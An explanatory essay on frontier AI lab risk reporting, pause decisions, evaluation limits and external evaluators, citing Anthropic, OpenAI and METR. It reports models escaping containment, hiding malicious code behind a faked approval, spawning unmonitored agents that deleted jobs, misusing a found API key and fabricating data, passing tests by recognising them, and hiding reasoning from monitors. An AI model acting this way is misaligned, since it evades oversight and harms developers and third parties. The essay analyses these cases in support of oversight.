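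A serious weakness of triggers is that someone has to notice the change and admit that it counts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. If so, the trigger fired almost four months late.

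Counting expected models is still a good idea because it lets a lab act before a dangerous model exists. But a lab that has to decide for itself whether a trigger has been met also needs scheduled reassessments, which limit the delay if it misses one.

### Anthropic's schedule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and no later version had appeared by early December. Its schedule works like this:

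1. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model.
2. Each report has a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. The report may include newer information, but Anthropic doesn't promise that this information is complete.
3. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes an analysis of the new model as well. An analysis in a system card counts.
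4. If it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of that finding.
5. The next regular report reviews decisions to deploy models internally since the last one, and considers whether they still look reasonable.

Anthropic introduced the coverage date in version 3.4 so that staff could be thorough without squeezing in last-minute changes. This seems sensible for a document that ran to 186 pages in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), provided that urgent news can reach the public another way, as the analyses between reports are supposed to ensure.

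For internal models, though, the 30 days for publishing start when Anthropic finds that a model poses significantly greater risks. Employees could use a model for two months before the company reached that finding, and Anthropic could then take another month to publish and still comply with its policy. A better rule would start the 30 days when staff first use the model. Anthropic already reviews models before deploying them internally, so it would have some evidence by then.

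The word "significantly" causes another problem. Once Anthropic has publicly analysed a model, that model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a series of modest improvements might never require an extra analysis, however large their total. The regular report would then be the only safeguard against this drift, and the policy sets no automatic penalty if the report is late.

### Other schedules, voluntary and legal

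The requirements in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depend mainly on a model's capabilities. When a model reaches the "High" level in a dangerous area, the company must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or crossing these levels, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

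OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in Europe and California. Under this framework, OpenAI checks every six months whether its model reports need updating, and sooner if certain triggers occur, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the legal one depends on how much computing power went into a model. Anyone checking OpenAI's compliance therefore has to determine which rules apply.

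Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind assesses the risks of a new frontier model when it first deploys the model externally, and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The company also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This approach ties assessments to real changes, but the company has to judge which changes are material.

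The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires both scheduled updates and updates prompted by specific events. A company that signs the Code must update its report on a model when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Possible reasons include further training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses involving that model or a similar one. If the company makes a deliberate change that calls for an update, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market.

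For its most capable models on the market, the company must also send an updated report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. It can skip an update if nothing relevant about the model has changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The second exception makes sense for a single release, but it relies on a forecast, and AI companies often miss their release dates.

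California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models they may never release. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. Three months is shorter than the EU's interval, but a developer may propose a longer one, and the summaries aren't public.

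### How quickly a risk profile goes out of date

If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over an interval of *L* months.

If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, in one month and by a factor of about 3.4 in seven months.

One can take a measured value of *d* from METR's work on the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025, METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, it estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023. The table also includes a doubling time of two months, in case progress speeds up further.

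| Doubling time | Growth after 1 month | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 months (METR, since 2019) | 1.10 times | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 4.3 months (METR, since 2023) | 1.17 times | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |
| 4 months (illustrative) | 1.19 times | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months (illustrative) | 1.41 times | 4.0 times | 11.3 times |

These factors describe capability, and risk may change faster or slower than capability does. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and a better filter can reduce the risk while capability grows. But a small gain in capability can also make an attack possible for the first time.

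For example, Anthropic published a report on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days earlier, which is the longest gap the policy allows. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between those dates, so the report did not have to cover it, although the model had its own system card.

If capability doubled every four months, it would have grown by 19% before anyone outside Anthropic could read the report. METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date, by which time capability would have grown by a factor of 1.9. According to thezvi, Anthropic had a newer internal model by then, Model 4, and METR was also estimating how much it was speeding up the company's research.

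If Anthropic takes the full six months, its next report will appear in mid-February 2027. Just before that, the August report will be seven months out of date and, on the same assumption, capability will have grown by a factor of 3.4.

The interval between reports matters more than the lag. In August, thezvi complained that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Removing the lag would reduce the worst case from 3.4 to 2.8, while publishing every three months with the same lag would reduce it to 2. Anthropic could do the latter without changing its policy, which already allows a three-month interval.

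A lab can also base its reporting schedule on how much capability growth it is willing to tolerate. If it never wants capability to more than double before its next report, the interval between reports plus the lag must be no longer than the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, the lab could publish every three months with a lag of one month.

If progress became twice as fast, the doubling time would fall to two months, and the lab would have to publish monthly with the same lag. Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research in roughly this way, as two years' worth of progress in one. The company now expects to be in that situation, but it still schedules reports every three to six months. Monthly reports of 186 pages would probably waste everyone's time. A short monthly update on new models, wider access and failed safeguards would be much more practical.

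### Continue, restrict or stop

Sometimes a lab discovers that its risk assessment is out of date while the model is running. A proper reassessment may take weeks, and in the meantime the lab can continue as before, restrict what the model can do, or stop using it.

A lab can reasonably continue when its conclusion would hold even if the new information turned out to be bad. METR, for example, thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the threshold for automated research, but still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If the doubt concerns a particular use, such as giving the model to customers or connecting it to the internet, it makes sense to restrict that use. If the lab doubts that it can contain the model at all, it should stop.

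In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each task before allowing it to resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

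On 7 August, OpenAI found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. A rule that applied only to released models would not have required the pause.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives the attack and the Astra finding as the two developments behind the company's concern. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while using smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. This was a sensible compromise, because a lab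 that stops everything can't learn whether it is safe to restart.

OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitored. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. This rule is good because it makes staff pause when they are unsure. But a model could keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is a long time for a capable hacker.

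The new measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's DNS settings, which control how computers look up internet addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The company learned less about the models during that time, but stopping the evaluations was probably still right, since it could not safely test the models until it had fixed their isolation.

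OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its frontier training environments. It has also built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Noticing a problem and deciding to give that order will now likely take longer than the halt itself.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published while the September pause was still in force, OpenAI argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI describes this as an aim and admits that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

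OpenAI now requires a review before staff use a model and another before its release. Both are good times to reassess risk, because more people are about to gain access to the model and it will be able to affect more systems. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model. Once staff are using it, the model can reach far more of the company's systems, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour and on real-time monitoring.

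Both of the year's escapes happened during research or testing, before the models had been reviewed for staff use. Reviews between stages would not have caught them, so a lab also needs checks within each stage. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change the training.

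Anthropic moved the first phase of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could meet higher safety and security standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. A delay like this is easier to plan than an emergency stop, and it doesn't depend on something going wrong first. The decision was still voluntary. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in some situations involving competitors and otherwise leaves the choice to the company.

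A pause can put a lab behind its competitors when leading labs are only a few months apart, so the lab will be under pressure to end it early. It should write down its conditions for restarting before that pressure builds. OpenAI's condition for the paused Astra work was fairly clear, since each task had to move to an environment that met the new security standard. For its largest training run, the company wanted "more evidence of alignment", a condition that is much easier to reinterpret when a competitor is about to release a new model.

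## Judging the risk and having the judgment checked

A lab's decision to continue, restrict or stop depends on how dangerous it thinks its model is, but no test measures danger directly. A test shows what the model did in one setup. Someone at the lab then has to judge how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster, and most arguments about risk reports are about this step.

### From test results to a rating

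Judging the risk starts with finding out the most the model can do. Testers should give it good tools, several attempts and software that helps it through long tasks, because an attacker may do the same. The result can still depend on the testers' choices, which a lab hides if it publishes only a final score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it had access to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning, but it warned that the measurement depended heavily on how its staff handled the results.

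The lab then has to estimate what the tests missed. Users find better prompts and tools in the months after a release, so a model that narrowly fails a dangerous task today may manage it later with the same weights.

Next, the lab subtracts the risk its safeguards remove, which depends on both how well they work and how much traffic they cover. Suppose a filter runs on a fraction *c* of all traffic and stops a fraction *e* of the dangerous requests it checks. The share that gets through is 1 − *ce*. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests and runs on all traffic lets 1% through. If it runs on only 98% of traffic, about 3% gets through, so a 2% gap in coverage roughly triples the remaining risk. The real increase may be larger, because attackers look for gaps.

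Finally, the lab states how much risk remains and how sure it is. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote out the calculation for misalignment. As thezvi describes it, the total risk is the sum, over several kinds of misalignment, of:

probability that it exists × expected catastrophic harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

One kind is misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. The other two are severe misalignment that it has missed, occurring either in many situations or only in particular ones.

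thezvi calls this an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition and helps only if someone can estimate the terms. Anthropic mostly estimates them in words. The estimates also depend on one another, because much of the argument rests on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at acting in secret. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this one is false. Several terms would then be too low at once, and the total could be badly wrong even if each estimate had looked cautious.

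Anthropic did use numbers for novel biological weapons. It gives each well-resourced group a 1–10% chance of trying to develop one, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5–20% chance per decade of deliberate or accidental release. Multiplying these gives a risk of release between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic cites an overall risk of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is about the combined risk from ten such groups.

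The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the numbers are imprecise, but thezvi could still say exactly which of them he disputed. He thinks the estimated chance of release is far too low, especially for accidents.

### Where tests mislead

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability.

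One replacement is CoBench, which tests how well a model can substitute for researchers. The model has to find the root causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic leaves out the problems that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, solved reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

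But on a broader index of capability, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which thezvi equates to roughly a month of progress. The other measure shows a large jump, so the lab has to decide which to rely on.

Tests of behaviour have a different problem because a model may recognise them. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it a set of tasks called ImpossibleCode. The model cheated much less when the instructions presented the tasks as a test of cheating, and it often reasoned that passing the test meant not cheating. Before the training, that framing had made little difference. The experiment shows that a model can pass a test because it has recognised it, but not how often ordinary models do this, since Anthropic had deliberately made this one worse.

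Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would often recognise the test and behave well because of it. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous tendency, and that a test would reveal the tendency 90% of the time if the model didn't recognise it as a test. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. Now suppose a dangerous model would recognise the test nine times out of ten and behave well whenever it did. The test would then reveal the tendency only 9% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance to just over 9%.

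Anthropic argues that this kind of awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. thezvi replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerous, which is the case the tests are meant to detect. The calculation supports him, unless Anthropic has other evidence.

The model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. But Anthropic found that it had accidentally let this reasoning influence rewards in 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview. A model trained this way can learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring.

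Testers also run short of computing power and time. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the usual safeguards meant to keep them from hacking.

Ten runs led to 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol two. In the most serious case, one model offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change.

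If every run were equally likely to go wrong, a tester who could do only ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing none go wrong.

Labs have the least time to assess risk when they are about to let their own staff use a model. Anthropic's review at that stage is much shorter than its review before release. It consists mainly of discussions among senior staff and others involved, and most of the evidence comes from older versions of the model. The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-release tests when Anthropic described it in August. A review like this may be unavoidable for a first, limited trial, but it is a weak basis for letting a whole company use the model.

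### Anthropic's ratings in February and August

Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026, from February and August, cover the same four threats, so comparing them shows how a lab's judgment changes. The table gives their ratings side by side.

| Threat | February | August | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low | Incidents in cybersecurity tests |
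| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | Tests no longer registered improvements |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (corrected in August to low) | Low | Filters had been off for contractors |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change |

The misalignment rating rose mainly because of the UK institute's test. The test began ten days after the report's coverage date, and the institute announced the results on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic published its report ten days later, before it had read the transcripts. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it raised the rating because it had become less certain of them.

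Uncertainty is a sound reason to raise a risk rating, as the arithmetic shows. Suppose a lab estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is badly wrong, in which case the true chance would be 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 9,100, or eleven times the lab's estimate. When an estimate is this small, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning behind it is mistaken.

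Anthropic had other reasons to doubt its argument. Part of that argument is that staff would notice if a model misbehaved repeatedly inside the company. But in one incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents that worked outside the company's monitoring. Staff found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks it meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

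thezvi also found a problem within the report. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone secretly training a model to have harmful aims, as low. A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk could not have been "very low" anyway. He would be inclined to call it medium.

On automated research, Anthropic argues that its models can't yet replace its whole research staff. Claude writes a large majority of the code in the company's products, and Anthropic says this has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It treats a doubling as an early warning. The outcome it fears most is a feedback loop that would multiply effective AI progress by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. The gap between the warning and that outcome looks comfortable, provided that Anthropic can tell when its research speed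 has doubled. It is less able to tell than it was in February, because its clearest tests are saturated.

The correction on known weapons is the most instructive, because the models hadn't changed. Anthropic introduced its blocking filters for biology in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often too loosely to stop even an attacker with limited resources.

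The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked, so nothing unusual reached a reviewer.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people whose job was to attack the model, and 62 from neither group. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad purposes.

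Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and useful help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained contact. This is plausible but not conclusive. The figures average about 2,700 exchanges per contractor, so many people had sustained contact with the models even if each conversation was brief. In the same report, Anthropic argues for keeping customers' data longer because a weapons project may involve many requests that look harmless individually. The same reasoning applies to contractors, so a review should link each person's conversations. thezvi adds that one good answer could be enough for someone stuck on one step.

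The February report left out the feedback platforms. In terms of the earlier formula, Anthropic had a fair idea of how well its filters worked but was wrong about how much traffic they covered. It now thinks other gaps like this are more likely. That seems right, and it is a good reason for a lab to check regularly that its safeguards are running.

### Whether anyone can check a verbal rating

Anthropic gives no strict definition of "very low" or "low", so a reader can't easily tell whether a rating was right. We would expect a year without a catastrophe whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20.

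Verbal risk ratings are nearly as hard to compare over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the misalignment risk from the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same phrase in February 2026 for the considerably stronger Opus 4.6. The risk may have stayed the same or grown several times over while staying in the same category.

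The categories also change. In February, Anthropic's definition of the sabotage threat included innocent mistakes a model might make when the stakes were high. The August version excludes honest mistakes, according to thezvi, so the rating went up even though the definition became narrower. For novel weapons, Anthropic used to ask whether a model could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now asks whether the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

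Even the record of past ratings is easy to misread. February's summary table rated the risk from automated research "very low", but the chapter itself called it "low for the time being". ai.rud.is describes the August rating of "low" as unchanged.

A lab can also truthfully call a risk's probability low when the expected damage is large. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It thinks a novel pathogen could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19, and its estimates of the annual chance of such a catastrophe go up to 0.2%. If AI raised that chance by a tenth, to 0.22%, it would add tens of billions of dollars a year to the expected damage.

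Even very wide numerical ranges would help, because readers could see when they changed. A lab could also make forecasts about events that happen often enough to check. For example, it could publish the probability that, before the next report, it will discover another safeguard that has been off for over a month. After a few reports, outsiders would know whether its forecasts were any good. ai.rud.is similarly calls the ratings the least interesting part of the August report and the accounts of incidents the most useful, because the accounts contain specific claims that someone could prove wrong.

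Labs should also leave their corrections visible. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic added a list of changes. One change clarified that an attack exercise had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Anyone who had relied on the first version could see what to reconsider.

Companies are easier to compare when the same people assess all of them than when each has a separate report with its own definitions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR looked at the risk from misaligned AI agents inside all four companies during the same month.

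### METR's review of the February report

Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to test a risk rating, so outside reviewers have to check the argument behind it. For example, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the February rating but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated by February, so its case depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even unanimous answers could not have shown that the risk was very low.

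The survey's wording also favoured a reassuring answer. Anthropic told employees that the survey would help it rule the capability in or out, but introduced the main question as about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five, which could only make the results more reassuring. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them. It also doubts that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, partly because of its own trials with software developers.

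METR's broader objection would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had argued only that its model could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely, but wanted Anthropic to give an argument for it.

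Evidence from elsewhere persuaded METR that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found limits to Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it arrived only after the release. A lab deciding whether to deploy its next model won't have similar evidence, so it needs an argument that doesn't depend on it.

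METR also found a mistake in how Anthropic reported the survey. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and that the five employees had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

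METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to specify that the software improvements in the question were "modest", so it wrote a second version of its review without those two complaints. Both versions contain the main objections, and METR recommends that readers use the original.

METR began its review on 6 March and sent Anthropic both versions on 27 April, 20 days after Anthropic had published its update on the stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It did not veto or redact anything, but a reader of a favourable review would want to know that Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

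### Assessors inside the labs

A reviewer who works from documents can check only what the lab thought to write down. Even careful reading would not have revealed the contractor platforms that February's report left out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. This testing also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, therefore wants outsiders to work inside the labs with the same access as employees.

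Both Anthropic and OpenAI promised something like this in September 2026. Anthropic's reason, given in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that some relevant information would help attackers or competitors, so the company can't publish it but can let outsiders examine it and publish their conclusions. The table compares the access that Anthropic then gave METR with the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research.

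| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | What it needs for four agreed questions |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack, and restrictions on talking to staff |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can challenge them in public | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
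| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports, with conditions on using what staff say |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms for METR, which are clearly the stronger of the two. Six people with company laptops and desks can investigate things they didn't know to ask about. They would have had a reasonable chance of finding the contractor setting, though Anthropic's own staff had the same chance for eleven months and missed it.

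METR is the exception among Anthropic's assessors, however. The company plans three tiers of access, and assessors in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier for its review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. That chapter contains the report's most serious correction, so it would be a good place for Anthropic to start giving up control over publication.

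OpenAI chose four organisations and gave each a defined job. Apollo Research is looking in training, tests and internal use for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR is carrying out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

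Depending on the job, this access can include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

But it falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee may well decide not to contact them. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist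 yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That right makes the restriction much less harmful, because readers will know that something is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the freedom to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

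Redactions also need outside review. In August, Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of ten security measures without saying which six. It may have had good reason, since a list of weak points would help a thief. For its 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed METR the redacted passages and asked whether removing them was appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). This check takes little effort, and any lab that redacts a risk report could do the same.

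For the August report, Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 review part of the draft. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, called the section it covered largely faithful but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the evidence justified. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment when it could have given a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but kept the redaction.

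A review by the model under assessment can't count as independent, as Claude pointed out, but it is still useful as a quick search for omissions. Claude's review also revealed to readers that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating.

Delay can weaken a review as much as redaction does. OpenAI's agreements let it request a delay in publication, according to the company's November announcement. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. In other cases, the contract should set a deadline, because a finding about a model the lab has already replaced will change very little.

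Both companies still choose who assesses them, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic partly addressed this in April, when it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust did not request a review of the August report. It should request one for the next report, so that at least one review is requested by someone other than management.

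## Finding flaws and deciding how serious they are

Outsiders may review a lab's risk report once or twice a year, but flaws turn up in between, usually one at a time and often reported by people who can see only part of the problem. The lab has to collect these flaw reports and work out which matter, because the same short message could describe a nuisance at one hotel or the first sign of a break-in.

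### Where reports come from

Internal testing can catch a flaw before it affects anyone outside the lab. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six examples of misbehaviour from training and evaluation (Rai, *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*). In one, a model found an API key (a password for software) in a public repository, used it without permission, and then made up figures when it couldn't get the real ones.

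Testers mostly find the kinds of failure they look for. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI improved its automatic monitor using what it had learned and reviewed old transcripts. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI had these transcripts before the attack but didn't know what to search them for.

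Real use reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) explains how OpenAI has reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations, pick out those in which the user's mood got worse, and judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. One user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT didn't check what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote a macro that deleted entire rows. The mistake came to light only after the user ran the macro and complained.

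Conversations that turned sour were roughly twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models, so they are a good place to start looking, but most violations are probably elsewhere. If 5% of conversations turn sour, they contain just under 10% of the violations. A user who believes a confident wrong answer has no reason to be upset, and the person harmed may not be in the conversation. ChatGPT once helped a user write a plea for a gift card, which may have been part of a romance scam, and OpenAI's search found it only because the user's own messages sounded distressed. OpenAI also searches only the conversations of users whose settings allow it.

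Staff know about problems that don't appear in any transcript, such as a safety test that a team skipped before a launch. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages employees and contractors to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first. They can also raise them, anonymously if they prefer, with the compliance team, which can pass them to senior leaders or a board committee. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but it doesn't formally investigate the concern. Someone who reports misconduct should normally hear back within 30 days, but the policy sets no such deadline for safety concerns. Safety concerns seem to need one more, because the company's models can break into other companies.

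Since September, any OpenAI employee has also been able to flag a possible case of misalignment for investigation, and each case follows one of several review tracks. This should help, but employees will still report only what they recognise as a problem, and many will assume a colleague has already reported it.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. According to Rai, researchers at the startup Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code. They proved it by proposing a change to the code, left sensitive material alone and reported the weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed. Bounties suit flaws like these because the researchers and the company can agree on what happened and when it is fixed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many programmes exclude bias, misinformation and other bad behaviour,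 and some accept only invited researchers. Someone who reported the hotel assistant that mistakes questions for cancellations would probably not be paid.

Independent researchers choose their own questions, don't depend on the lab for a salary, and far outnumber the people any lab could hire. But they usually see only what a model does in public, and they may not be able to tell whose model it was. Evaluators with inside access, such as METR, can see more, though only within the agreed scope and dates. METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

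### Legal protection for researchers

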